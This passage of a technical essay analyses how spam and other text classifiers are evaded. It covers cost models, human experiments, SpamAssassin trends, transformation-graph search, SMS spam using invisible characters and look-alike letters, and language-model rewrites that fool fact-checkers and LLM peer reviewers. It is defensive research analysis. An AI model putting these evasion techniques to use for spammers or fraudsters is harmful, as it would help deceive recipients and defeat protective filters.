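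and one that the filter blocked scored zero. An unaltered message would have scored 100 if it had passed, while a cost of 1 reduced the score to 22. A sample screen in the paper has a score of 57, which corresponds to a cost of about 0.37, so the software must have scaled the number of changed words in some way.

Ke and colleagues paid each participant one dollar per task plus four cents for each point of the best score, for a maximum of five dollars. To compare the ten emails, they rescaled the scores so that the lowest on each email became 10 and the highest 100. The table gives the averages.

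| Filter | l1 cost | Equivalence-based cost | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 24.02 | 30.06 | 26.87 |
| With 10% noise | 19.98 | 20.58 | 20.29 |

Participants scored 25% higher under the equivalence-based cost without noise, but only 3% higher with noise, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ke and colleagues had expected that penalizing substitutions less would make the task significantly easier, and they call the support for this hypothesis mixed.

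Even the 25% is hard to interpret. A message with a substituted word normally scores higher under the equivalence-based cost, which is designed to penalize substitutions less, so participants could have behaved identically under both costs and still earned different scores. The formula printed in the 2016 paper also swaps the roles of the ideal and altered messages. Taken literally, it adds one unit to the cost of deleting "pills" for every word in its class. This may be a misprint, but if the software worked this way, deletions also affected the two scores differently.

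### What the participants changed

Participants without noise made nearly 48 word edits per submission, and those with noise made about 46. Substitutions made up 52% of edits without noise and 47% with it. Most substitutions changed characters, and these accounted for more than 45% of all edits, while synonyms accounted for less than 3%.

The preference for misspellings makes sense because they are easier to come up with than synonyms. Replacing one or two letters of "pills" with other letters produces 6,375 strings, but a thesaurus offers only a handful of alternatives.

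The 45% figure probably overstates how often participants misspelled words on purpose. Ke and colleagues counted any replacement that differed by one or two characters, and they admit that some of these were coincidences, since many short words are only a few characters apart. More than 22% of the two-character replacements were not dictionary words, which suggests deliberate misspelling. The rest were real words, and some may have been as useless to the sender as "bills".

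Participants got better at passing the filter with experience. But there was little evidence that their passing messages moved closer to the ideal one, even though closer messages earned them more. In the standard model, the sender looks for the lowest-cost evasion, whereas these participants mainly learned how to pass. They also spent more time on the next attempt after their score had improved, and less after several blocked submissions in a row. Blocked submissions don't reduce an algorithm's effort in this way, so its query count may overstate how persistent a human sender would be.

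### The effect of noise

The filter blocked 77% of submissions without noise and 82% with it. This gap understates the difference in what participants submitted. On the same texts, the noisy filter would have blocked only about 72%, because its random reversals would have let more through. For it to block 82%, participants must have submitted texts of which the underlying filter would have blocked about 90%.

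After a reversed verdict, the odds that the filter would block the next submission were more than 20 times higher. Each reversal also multiplied the odds of a block by about 1.5 for the rest of the task. Most submissions should have been blocked, so most reversals let a bad text through, and participants probably wasted their next attempts on small variations of it.

Noise also makes the filter less accurate. Reversing 10% of this filter's verdicts would lower its accuracy from 91% to about 83%, and many of the new errors would be legitimate messages that it blocked. Ke and colleagues recommend adding only a small amount of noise and warn that the owner has to balance it against the lost accuracy.

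The experiment also supports the argument for larger vocabularies. Emails in which the filter recognised a larger share of the words were harder to disguise. In a statistical model of the noisy condition, raising this share by ten percentage points slightly more than doubled the odds that the filter would block a submission. But the experiment used only ten emails, and they may have differed in other ways that made some harder to disguise.

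Ke and colleagues then built a model that predicts which words a participant will change next. Its simulated scores reproduced the effect of noise well. Without noise, however, it predicted a 10% advantage for the equivalence-based cost, less than half of what they had observed.

### What the experiment leaves open

Ke and colleagues would have preferred to study real spammers but could not recruit enough of them, so their participants were not spammers. The researchers also assume that evading a filter is largely manual work. That may be true of a carefully written phishing email, but Kaspersky described generating text automatically from templates as one of the tricks spammers were using in 2006.

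More importantly, nobody received the altered emails. Participants earned more the closer they stayed to the ideal message, so the experiment shows how people behave under that incentive, but not whether distance from the ideal message measures what a spammer loses. A participant might earn nearly the full five dollars after changing "pills" to "bills", even though a spammer who made that change would sell nothing.

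*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) comes closer to measuring this loss. One group of crowdworkers replaced words in texts to change a classifier's verdict, and a separate group judged whether the altered texts still expressed the same sentiment and read naturally. Under similar constraints, people and algorithms produced texts that were about equally natural and grammatical. A spammer also needs readers to click a link or buy something, which is harder to achieve than sounding natural.

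### How real spam changed

Collections of old spam show how spammers altered text when they had no incentive to keep it close to the original. Researchers have mostly studied these collections with SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with hundreds of rules. Each rule detects one technique, such as spelling Viagra as "Viaggra", and adds points to the message's score, so the filter works much like the linear ones described earlier.

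*Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (Pu and Webb, 2006) tracked how many messages each rule matched from month to month. *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman) repeated the study with 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007. In the original study, 48% of the techniques died out, 13% persisted, and 39% fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern. The corresponding figures in the repeat study were 51%, 31% and 18%.

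The two studies agree that about half of the techniques died out, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence. Pu and Webb did not publish their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to write their own. Their criteria also count a technique as extinct if it hardly ever appeared. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, and many of the rules differed.

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, examined whether the filter drove these changes. They ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The rules introduced in nearly every version matched fewer messages after its release, which suggests that spammers noticed and changed their methods. Subject lines entirely in capitals, for example, fell from 13% of spam to 1% after a rule against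 them appeared. Tricks that used HTML formatting code to disguise words peaked around 2003 and declined after the 2004 version began to detect them.

Other techniques became more common after the filter started checking for them. The share of spam with illegal characters in the subject line, for example, rose from 1% to 5%. Calais Guerra and colleagues list ten persistent techniques, half of which concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the mail server rather than the wording of the message.

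Differences in effort could explain part of this pattern. Writing a subject line in lower case takes a spammer almost no effort. Kaspersky reported that spammers in 2006 sent most of their mail from infected home computers, and they may have had no easy way to change how those machines identified themselves. If so, spammers quickly drop the techniques they can easily replace and keep the others.

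But many spammers didn't make even the easy changes. In 2010, about 20% of spam still belonged to a group that all six versions detected well. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect these messages used undisguised words such as "Viagra" and "pill". They suggest some spammers relied on old mailing software or still believed the old methods worked. Even if the formula assigns a swap zero cost, the sender must know the swap is needed and have a program that makes it.

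These studies can't show how often spammers used synonyms. A SpamAssassin rule detects only techniques that its developers have noticed, so a message that replaces "money" with "cash" may match fewer rules. The fall in matches shows that spammers stopped using techniques the rules detect, but not what they did instead.

Recent spam appears to be moving away from misspellings. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* reports on a study by researchers at Columbia University and their partners. The study's lead author, Wei Hao, told TechRepublic that attackers mainly use AI to evade filters and to reduce grammatical errors and typos. In Columbia Engineering's account of the study, he says the cleaner text makes spam harder to detect. In 2016, Ke and colleagues' participants rarely used synonyms, perhaps because thinking of them took effort, but a language model can rewrite an entire message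 in seconds.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier findings that filters based on keywords and other fixed features become much less effective when a language model has rephrased the message. A rephrased advertisement may share few words with the original and still make the same offer. The l1 cost includes every changed word, and the equivalence-based cost excludes only those that have a one-word equivalent in the new text.

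## Which changes are possible, and what they cost

A high cost of evasion stops only senders with small budgets, but a filter stops every sender, however much they stand to gain, if no text they can write and deliver gets past it. The distance between two word vectors is always finite, so it doesn't distinguish expensive evasion from impossible evasion.

In the running example, the feasibility and cost of evading the filter depend heavily on which changes the sender may make. Only the permitted changes vary in the table; the filter's weights and the cost of one unit per word stay the same.

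| What the sender may do | Lowest cost of an evasion |
|---|---|
| change any entry of the word vector by any amount | 1.33 |
| add or delete whole words | 2 |
| the same, but keep "pills" and "example.com" | 3 |
| the same, but only delete words | no evasion exists |

In the last row, deleting every other word takes only 3.0 off the score, so the filter still flags the message.

Keeping "pills" is the sender's choice. A sender who names the product on the website instead can drop the word, and the minimum in the third row falls back to 2.

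### From a word vector back to a text

Many of the calculations so far produce a word vector, but the sender needs a message. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Its experiments are on Android malware, but it describes attacks on text, images and PDF files in the same terms.

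Calculating the word vector $\varphi(z)$ of a text $z$ is easy, but finding a text that has a given vector is not. Some vectors correspond to no text, such as the one with −1/3 in the entry for "pills". Others correspond to many texts, because the vector ignores word order. For example, the nine words of the padded message can be arranged in 362,880 orders.

Even when a suitable text exists, writing it usually changes more than the sender planned. To add "meeting" in a way that a reader would accept, the sender has to put it in a sentence. "See you at the meeting" also adds "see", "you" and "the". If these have no weight, the score falls by 1.5 as planned. If the sender writes "Order before the meeting" and the filter has a weight of 1.0 for "order", the score falls by only 0.5. Pierazzi and colleagues call such extra changes side-effect features. With $\delta$ for the planned change and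 $\eta$ for the side effects, the altered text $z'$ has the vector

$$\varphi(z') = \varphi(z) + \delta + \eta.$$

The side effects can help or hurt the sender, and in general nobody can calculate them in advance. In the malware attack, the researchers inserted slices of code from harmless apps into a malicious one, where they never run, much as a spammer pads an advertisement with sentences from office mail. Because each slice comes with other code that it depends on, the researchers tested each one in a minimal app, recorded every feature it added, and discarded slices that made an app look more malicious overall.

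Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about when a calculation on vectors carries over to real objects.

- A real evasion exists only if some vector that meets the known constraints passes the filter. If the calculation finds no such vector, the sender can stop looking.
- The reverse holds if the attacker can turn every permitted vector into a valid object that has exactly those features.

Images come close to meeting the second condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but text does not, since a word usually needs other words around it. A calculation on word vectors can therefore prove that a filter is safe from a given set of changes, but not that it is vulnerable. The proof also depends on the constraints being loose enough, because the sender may find a real text whose vector they exclude.

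### What an altered text must satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint on a realistic attack. Each had appeared in earlier papers, but never all four together. The right-hand column applies them to the running example.

| Constraint | Requirement | For the pill advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | the attacker can make the change automatically | a program can add, delete or misspell words |
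| Preserved semantics | the original and the altered object give the same results on a set of tests | the link still works and the reader can still tell what is for sale |
| Plausibility | the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | the recipient doesn't dismiss the message as garbled |
| Robustness to preprocessing | automatic steps other than the classifier don't undo the change | a spelling corrector doesn't turn "pi11s" back into "pills" |

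The second constraint refers to tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. For a spam message, a program can easily check that "example.com" is still there by comparing two strings. Testing whether the offer still means the same thing is much harder.

The formal version of the last constraint requires that preprocessing leave the altered object unchanged. This is stricter than a spammer needs, because the text only has to pass the classifier after preprocessing. For example, converting all mail to lower case changes most messages, but it doesn't restore a missing "pills". A spelling corrector restored much of a news classifier's accuracy against DeepWordBug, so that attack often failed even the weaker requirement.

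Pierazzi and colleagues use their list to compare published attacks. They report that the text attack they examined did not explicitly consider preprocessing. It relied on a short edit distance to keep the text plausible, with a user study as a check.

Constraints alone don't determine which permitted text the sender should choose. In this framework, the sender looks for the valid object with the most favourable score, without considering which changes they would prefer to make. A padded message and a misspelled one may both satisfy all four constraints, although the sender would much rather send one than the other.

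### A graph of permitted changes

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, combine constraints and prices in what they call a transformation graph. Each node of the graph is a text that the sender could produce. An arrow leads from one text to another if a single permitted change turns the first into the second, and each arrow has a price. Any series of changes is then a path through the graph, and its cost is the sum of the prices along it. The cost of an altered text $x'$ is that of the cheapest path from the ideal message $x$:

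$$C(x, x') = \min_{\text{paths from } x \text{ to } x'} \; \sum_{k} \omega(v_{k-1}, v_k),$$

where $v_0, v_1, \ldots$ are the texts along the path, starting with $x$ and ending with $x'$, and $\omega$ is the price of one change.

In the graph, a costly change is an arrow with a high cost, and an impossible change has no arrow. If no path leads from the ideal message to a text that passes the filter, the sender can't evade it.

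The arrows also remove two faults of the l1 cost mentioned earlier. Because they have a direction, deleting "pills" can have a higher cost than putting it back. The cost of deleting "buy" can also depend on whether the rest of the message still contains the offer.

Someone still has to choose the arrows and their costs. Choosing the arrows is harder than it looks, because every text along a path has to be a node. If removing only one of two words would make a sentence ungrammatical, the graph needs an arrow that removes both at once. Otherwise it wrongly excludes the text without those words.

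Kulynych and colleagues show that many existing attacks, including five on text, are searches of such graphs. In DeepWordBug, for example, each arrow represents substituting, inserting or deleting a character. The five attacks differ in which changes they allow, what cost they assign to each change, and how they choose the next step. None of them is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost evasion.

### How A* finds the cheapest evasion

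A graph of texts is far too large to search in full, but the unconstrained distance discussed in earlier sections shows which parts to skip.

Suppose the price of each change equals the l1 distance it covers, weighted if necessary. Let $x^*$ be the cheapest feasible text that passes, and let $r(x)$ be the smallest l1 change that would get past the filter if every entry could take any value. Then

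$$r(x) \;\le\; \lVert x^* - x \rVert_1 \;\le\; C(x, x^*).$$

- The left-hand inequality holds because $x^*$ is one of the points that the unconstrained calculation considers, so the smallest change over all points can't be larger.
- The right-hand inequality holds because a path through several texts is at least as long as the straight line from its start to its end.

A norm distance calculated without the constraints is therefore a lower bound on what a real evasion costs. For a linear filter, it is again the gap divided by the largest weight, with each weight first divided by $a_i$, the price of changing that word by one unit:

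$$r(x) = \frac{\text{gap}(x)}{\max_i |w_i| / a_i}.$$

Kulynych and colleagues use this bound in A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each text it has reached, the algorithm adds the cost so far to the lower bound on the remaining cost. It continues from the text with the lowest total and stops when that text passes the filter.

In the running example, suppose deleting a word costs 2, adding one costs 1, and the sender refuses to delete "pills" or "example.com". No permitted change lowers the score by more than 1.5 per unit of cost, so evasion costs at least the gap divided by 1.5.

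| Words added to the ideal message | Cost so far | Gap | Least remaining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4.0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| meeting | 1 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| attached | 1 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| meeting, attached | 2 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| meeting, attached, thanks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

Every other text the algorithm has reached has a total of at least 3. Deleting "cheap", for instance, costs 2 and leaves a gap that would cost at least 1.67 more to close. Because the bound never overestimates the remaining cost, none of those texts can lead to an evasion that costs less than 3, so the padded message is provably the cheapest. The search continued from only four of the graph's 128 texts before it reached the answer. Uniform-cost search, which works through texts in order of cost and uses no bound, would have continued from eleven.

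The proof fails if a change can cost less than the distance it covers. Under Li and Vorobeychik's cost function, replacing "pills" with "tablets" has zero cost, although the l1 distance is 2. The l1 bound may then exceed the true remaining cost, so A* may discard the path to the lowest-cost evasion. An l1 distance is therefore too low if it ignores constraints, but can be too high if it ignores equivalent words. When a sender has both constraints and synonyms, we can't tell whether the distance is too low or too high without examining the permitted changes.

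For filters that aren't linear, the bound can take a lot of computation to calculate. Kulynych and colleagues instead used an approximation based on the slope of the filter's score, and found the lowest-cost evasion in every case they could check. But the approximation can be too high, so finding the lowest-cost evasion isn't guaranteed.

### What it costs to disguise a bot

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on Twitter accounts instead of messages. Their detector was a linear model that classified accounts as human or automated with 88% accuracy, using features such as the number of replies and the age of the account. They divided each numerical feature into 20 ranges. Each change either moved a numerical feature to an adjacent range or altered whether the account had used a particular app to post. The attacks started from 41 accounts that the detector had classified as bots.

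In the main experiment, the attacker could change every feature, and each change had the same price. A second experiment used dollar prices from online services of the time, which charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. In this experiment, the attacker could increase only four features: tweets, replies, likes per tweet and retweets per tweet.

| | Pass as human | Pass as human with at least 75% confidence |
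|---|---|---|
| Average changes needed (all features) | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Highest ratio of real minimum to unconstrained l1 distance | 26 | 486 |
| Accounts with any evasion (four features) | 70% | 19% |
| Lowest cost where an evasion exists | $0.02 | $3.80 |
| Average cost where an evasion exists | $35.70 | $57.60 |
| Highest cost where an evasion exists | $281.60 | $218.20 |

The extreme ratios of 26 and 486 probably come from accounts that were already very close to passing. The unconstrained distance for such an account is almost zero, but the attacker still has to make one whole change. Similarly, the sender of a message that scores just above the threshold has to change at least one whole word. In these cases the distance is still a valid lower bound, but it is a poor estimate of how much actually has to change.

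The dollar costs show why impossible cases need separate treatment. Passing with high confidence is the harder goal, yet its maximum cost is $218.20, compared with $281.60 for the easier one. The averages and maximums leave out accounts where evasion was impossible, which for the harder goal is 81% of them, leaving only about eight. Judging by the average alone, a defender would think that demanding high confidence raised the attacker's cost by about 60%, when its main effect was to make evasion impossible for most of the accounts where it had been possible. If the average included the impossible cases at infinite cost, it would be infinite for both goals. Reporting the share of impossible cases next to the average cost of the rest avoids both problems.

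The search was practical at this scale. A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search, but it wasn't always faster because calculating the bound also takes time. A version that accepts up to five times the minimum cost was about a thousand times faster. In the basic attack, it still found the minimum-cost evasion for every account, as did a simple search that kept only its best candidate.

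### Text messages that have to arrive

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) applies constraints of this kind to real spam text messages and tests whether the altered messages can be delivered. For visible changes, the attack could alter only the 500 most frequent keywords in the study's spam collection, could change at most one character in each keyword, and had to leave web links, email addresses and phone numbers untouched.

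The rule against changing links and phone numbers protects the payload, so it corresponds to preserved semantics. The one-character limit is a proxy for plausibility. It presumably applied to only five of the six types of visible change, since the sixth replaces whole words with related ones. The keyword list is harder to justify as a constraint, because nothing prevents a spammer from altering other words. It directs the attack to words a filter is likely to have learned, and a sender not restricted to the list might find easier evasions that the study missed.

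The study also includes changes that a reader can't see. Some insert invisible characters, some replace letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets, and some use control characters that make the phone display text in a different order from how it is stored. Edit distance counts each inserted or replaced character as one edit, just as it would in an obvious misspelling, so it greatly overstates the sales the sender loses through these changes. Whether the sender can use these changes depends on the channel.

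Salman and colleagues tested this by sending messages from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. They sent ten messages of each type for each combination of phone and channel. The invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact and displayed correctly every time. The messaging app on the sending phone corrupted the reordering characters while composing the message.

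All forty trials succeeded, but with so few, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. The test also used only one sending phone, and the reordering failed on that phone, not in the network, so the result may not hold for other software. Still, the test changes the assessment of the attack. Reordering fooled several publicly available classifiers about as badly as look-alike letters did in offline tests, so a researcher who skipped the delivery test would have listed it among the easiest evasions.

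The table shows the share of spam each filter caught. The middle column averages the six types of visible change, and the last column averages the two invisible types that survived delivery.

| Filter | Unaltered spam | Visible changes | Invisible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (phone app) | 89.6% | 62.1% | 41.9% |
| SMS Shield (phone app) | 78.5% | 63.4% | 44.0% |
| VeroSMS (phone app) | 79.3% | 65.6% | 43.4% |
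| Support vector machine using a bag of words | 76.8% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| BERT trained on recent text messages | 99.0% | 96.0% | 68.1% |

All three apps did worst against the changes that interfere least with reading. The bag-of-words filter did about equally badly against both kinds, as expected, since it treats any altered word as a different word. BERT's average for invisible changes combines two very different results. Invisible characters barely affected it, with 94.9% caught, but look-alike letters reduced the share to 41.3%.

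Salman and colleagues also report scores for the phone apps on reordered messages. These scores are hard to reconcile with the finding that such messages can't be delivered, and they don't show what a spammer could achieve.

### Profit instead of distance

The constraints determine which messages a sender can use, but not which are worth sending. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that an attacker's costs should be measured in money. They note that early work on spam filters used costs, but most researchers switched to mathematical distances after the discovery that image classifiers could be fooled. They study tabular data, such as records of payments or loan applications. One of their examples is a fraudulent payment of $200 from an Android phone. Switching to an iPhone would cost the fraudster something,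 but it makes little sense to ask whether the change is imperceptible.

They define the attacker's utility as the gain from an altered example minus the cost of producing it:

$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x').$$

The attacker goes ahead if the utility reaches a chosen margin $\tau$, which is zero for someone content to break even. If altering an example doesn't affect its gain, this amounts to a cost budget of $g(x) - \tau$, which is larger for more valuable examples. Dalvi and colleagues had used the same idea with a gain of 20 units for every delivered message, but here the gain can vary between examples.

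In one experiment, Kireev and colleagues simulated an attacker who disguises Twitter bots by buying older accounts, likes and retweets. In another, the attacker disguises fraudulent payments by changing the card type, email domain or device type. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three kinds of classifier.

| Limit on the attacker's spending | Twitter bots | Fraudulent payments |
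|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 68.2% |
| Higher fixed budget ($10,000 for bots, $30 for payments) | 85.4% | 56.6% |
| Lower fixed budget ($1,000 for bots, $10 for payments) | 80.2% | 45.3% |
| No more than the attack would gain | 21.6% | 56.2% |

Most of the bots could get past the classifiers, but only about a fifth could do so without losing money. The payment classifiers were much more vulnerable to profitable attacks, even though more evasions succeeded against the bot classifiers. These figures depend on the researchers' estimates of prices and gains, and on a greedy search that makes whichever change raises the score most for its cost. The search typically found the cheapest way to evade the classifier, but in a few cases the changes it chose cost more than 100 times the minimum.

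Kireev and colleagues assume in their main experiments that altering an example doesn't change its value, and they report that dropping the assumption made no significant difference. It would make a large difference for spam, because the text produces the sale. Their formula counts the work of editing in $c$ and any drop in sales in $g$, whereas Lowd and Meek's single weight per word has to cover both.

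The example below shows what the separation achieves. Suppose the ideal message would earn $1,000 if the filter let the whole mailing through. The labour and earnings figures are guesses, but their ordering is plausible.

| Altered message | Word edits | Labour | Earnings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| replace "pills" with "thanks" | 1 | $1 | $20 | $19 |
| misspell "cheap" and "pills" | 2 | $1 | $600 | $599 |
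| add "meeting", "attached" and "thanks" at the end | 3 | $1 | $900 | $899 |
| rewrite as a friendly note with the same offer | about 40 | $20 | $950 | $930 |

With these figures, the message with the most edits is the most profitable. Different guesses would change the order, but the number of edits affects the calculation only through the cost of labour, which is the smallest of the amounts. To account for risk, Kireev and colleagues suggest also subtracting the expected loss from being detected, which for a spammer might include the value of a suspended account.

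A defender doesn't know these amounts exactly, but Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough. A filter that is safe when the attacker's changes cost less is also safe when they cost more.

### When a program does the rewriting

A lower bound on prices becomes outdated when a cheaper method appears. In 2018, Kulynych and colleagues could reasonably assume that a bot's operator would pay $2 per reply. An operator with a language model would probably pay far less today, although the likes and retweets still have to come from other accounts.

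Automation saves a spammer more when a mailing needs more versions of its text. If a handwritten version costs $2, writing one and sending it to a million people costs 0.0002 cents per copy, so automation saves almost nothing. Writing a separate version for every recipient by hand would cost $2 million. If the mailing earns $1,000, separate versions are profitable only if each costs less than a tenth of a cent. A sender might instead write 1,000 versions and send each to 1,000 people, which would cost $2,000 by hand, twice what the mailing earns, but only $1 at a tenth of a cent per version. Senders have a reason to want many versions because mobile operators' firewalls look for large numbers of similar messages, as Salman and colleagues explain.

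Edit counts made some sense as a measure of labour when a person changed one word at a time, because forty substitutions took roughly twenty times as long as two. A language model that rewrites a message produces the whole text again, so the cost depends mainly on the message's length and hardly at all on how many words change. In the transformation graph, this adds an arrow from the ideal message to every rewrite the model might produce, all at about the same cost, whether the rewrite is two edits away or forty.

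Even before language models, software could make many edits with little human labour. Pierazzi and colleagues ran their malware attack against an ordinary detector and a hardened version designed to force attackers to change more features. The hardened version required more changes, but the attack program made them automatically, in a few minutes per app on average. It evaded both detectors with every app it processed without a software error.

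With automated rewriting, the sender's labour depends more on how many attempts fail and how much checking the rest need. If each rewrite costs $p$, a share $q$ of rewrites pass the filter, and checking a passing text costs $m$, the expected cost of one usable version is about

$$\frac{p}{q} + m,$$

leaving aside the cost of the queries and assuming that every passing text turns out to be usable. Suppose a rewrite costs a tenth of a cent and one in twenty passes. Finding one that passes then costs 2 cents. A person paid $12 an hour who spends ten seconds reading it adds another 3.3 cents. The check is now the larger expense, and it takes about as long for a text with two changed words as for one with forty. A program can confirm that the link is intact, but someone still has to judge whether the message sells pills, unless the sender is willing to leave that to a model as well.

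## Whether a small distance means a realistic text

A sender can pay someone to read each altered message before it goes out, but researchers who test an attack on thousands of texts rarely do this. They usually limit how far an altered text may be from the original and treat any text within the limit as usable. An l1 distance is at best a rough guide to edit distance, as shown earlier, and even an exact edit distance would help only if texts a few edits apart were equally usable.

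### What makes an altered text realistic

A realistic text meets four conditions. It arrives in a form the recipient can read, its payload is intact, it means what the sender needs it to mean, and it doesn't look garbled or suspicious to the recipient. How strict each condition is depends on the kind of text.

| Condition | Spam advertisement | Fake product review | False news item |
|---|---|---|---|
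| Delivery | reaches the inbox and displays correctly | the shop's website publishes it | the platform carries it |
| Payload | link, phone number or product name | usually none, because the page already names the product | the names, figures and events in the claim |
| Meaning | flexible, as long as people still want to buy | the opinion has to stay as positive or negative as before | exact, because a small change can make a false claim true |
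| Acceptability | the reader trusts it enough to click | spelling mistakes do little harm, because real customers make them | mistakes look suspicious, because readers expect edited prose |

A spammer can replace the entire sales pitch if the new one sells as well, but can't change a single character of the link. Someone writing a fake negative review has no link to preserve and can change "filthy" to "disgusting" without any loss, but changing it to "modest" would make the review too mild to put readers off.

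Delivery depends mainly on the channel, as the tests with text messages showed, so the rest of this section covers the other three conditions. Payload is usually a yes-or-no condition, since a link either works or doesn't. Acceptability varies by degree, and different readers will set different thresholds for it.

### The argument for distance

Researchers seldom explain why a small distance should mean a realistic text, but they seem to assume that the ideal message is realistic, that each edit makes it less realistic by about the same amount, and that these losses add up. If so, a text with few edits is still nearly as realistic as the ideal message.

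The argument still works if edits differ somewhat. Suppose each edit does at least $h_{\min}$ and at most $h_{\max}$ of harm, and the harms add up. After $d$ edits, the total harm $H$ satisfies

$$h_{\min}\,d \;\le\; H \;\le\; h_{\max}\,d.$$

If each edit does between $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ of harm and the sender can tolerate a total of $T$, every text with at most $T/h_{\max}$ edits is usable, and no text with more than $T/h_{\min}$ edits is. For example, if the sender can afford to lose $300 in sales and each edit loses between $50 and $100, up to three edits are always acceptable and more than six never are. With four to six edits, the answer depends on how much each edit loses.

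But a single edit can lose the whole $1,000 that the mailing would earn, while other edits do no harm, and both kinds are common in text. So even a low limit on the number of edits can't guarantee that the mailing still earns money, and any limit rules out some texts that would work just as well.

### One edit can ruin a text

Most readers will still understand "pills" written as "pi11s". But changing one character in a link, such as "example.com" to "examp1e.com", sends readers to a different site or to none, so the message sells nothing even though it looks almost the same.

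A single edit can also turn one word into another, such as "bear" into "beer". This matters for image generators, many of which process prompts with CLIP, a pair of models that represent captions and pictures as comparable lists of numbers. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Chanakya and colleagues (2024) that such an edit to a prompt can make the generator draw a different object. For some of its tests, the paper adopts Chanakya and colleagues' remedy of forbidding any edit that creates a new English word.

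In the running example, this rule would stop the sender from changing "pills" to "bills" but still allow "pi11s". It would also forbid the harmless change to "tablets" and allow "examp1e.com", which ruins the message. Other rules that Abad Rocamora and colleagues list include leaving short words alone, keeping the first and last letter of each word, and only replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. All these rules are meant to lower $h_{\max}$ by removing the most harmful edits. They make the distance a better proxy, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody anticipated.

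Whole words carry the same risk. Adding "not" to "the room was clean" is one word edit and reverses the review.

### Many edits can do little harm

The picture spam of 2006 is an extreme case. Turning an advertisement into a picture deletes every word from the email's text, yet the recipient still sees the whole offer. Biggio and colleagues report that when filters started extracting text from the pictures, spammers added random noise to the images to block the extraction.

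Paraphrases can also differ from the original by many edits and still have a similar meaning, so a limit of a few edits would exclude them. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, had a language model rewrite short political claims so that automated fact-checkers would misjudge them. The original claims averaged 103 characters, and the successful rewrites were on average 70 to 86 character edits away, depending on the fact-checker. All of these rewrites had passed several automatic checks of meaning and readability.

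Further edits can even make a text read more naturally. The padded message from earlier sections ends "now at example.com meeting attached thanks". Its payload is intact, but the last three words read oddly. The sender could replace them with "Thanks, see the attached notes from our meeting", which adds eight words instead of three but reads much better. If the five extra words have no weight in the filter, the score is the same.

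Edits also interact, as earlier examples showed, so the harm from several edits isn't the sum of the harm from each. Changing "These pills work" to "This pill works" takes three word edits and leaves a correct sentence, but making only one or two of them leaves a grammatical error.

### Comparing distance with judgements of meaning

These cases show that distance can fail as a measure of realism, but not how often it does. Finding out would require people to judge whether altered texts are realistic, independently of the distance. The 2016 experiment with paid participants doesn't answer this question, because nobody received the altered emails.

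*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software tool that alters texts in 68 ways, from typos and layout changes to complete paraphrases. To check whether the alterations preserve meaning, Tran had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts, three times each. Tran then compared the model's verdicts with the edit distance relative to text length and with the similarity between the two texts' embeddings.

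The rank correlation between edit distance and the judge's verdicts was −0.37. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more distant text was always less faithful, and 0 would mean no tendency either way. Embedding similarity correlated more strongly with the verdicts, at 0.57. As a rough measure, squaring these correlations shows that edit distance accounts for about 14% of the variation in the judge's rankings and embedding similarity for about 32%.

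Edit distance has a weak correlation of −0.37 with the judge's verdicts, in the direction we would expect if the argument for distance were right. Tran therefore goes a little too far in describing the two as nearly independent. Tran considers this an advantage because the tool's users want to know separately whether the wording and the meaning have changed. Still, the correlation is far too weak to justify accepting a text because of its distance alone.

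The 313 pairs also come from only six original texts, so the correlations might be quite different for other texts. Some of the disagreement probably comes from errors in the judge's scoring. It gave low marks to character-level changes such as look-alike letters, although, as Tran points out, a human reader recovers the same meaning from them.

### What readers notice

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also tested human readers in *Breaking the Reviewer*. They used five existing attacks to alter scientific papers so that language models acting as peer reviewers would give them higher scores. For each attack, they measured the share of characters changed within the sentences it altered. They also calculated BERTScore, which pairs each word or word fragment in one text with the most similar one in the other and averages the similarities, so identical texts score 1.

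They then recruited 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field. In one task, the students saw an original paper and its altered version and had to pick the altered one. In another, they saw only an altered paper, knew which attack had produced it, and had to find the altered paragraph.

| Attack | What it changes | Characters changed | BERTScore | Picked the altered paper | Found the altered paragraph |
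|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | adds punctuation inside words | 0.7% | 0.975 | 88% | 69% |
| DeepWordBug | misspells words | 0.9% | 0.982 | 62% | 96% |
| TextFooler | replaces words with synonyms | 7.6% | 0.989 | 63% | 26% |
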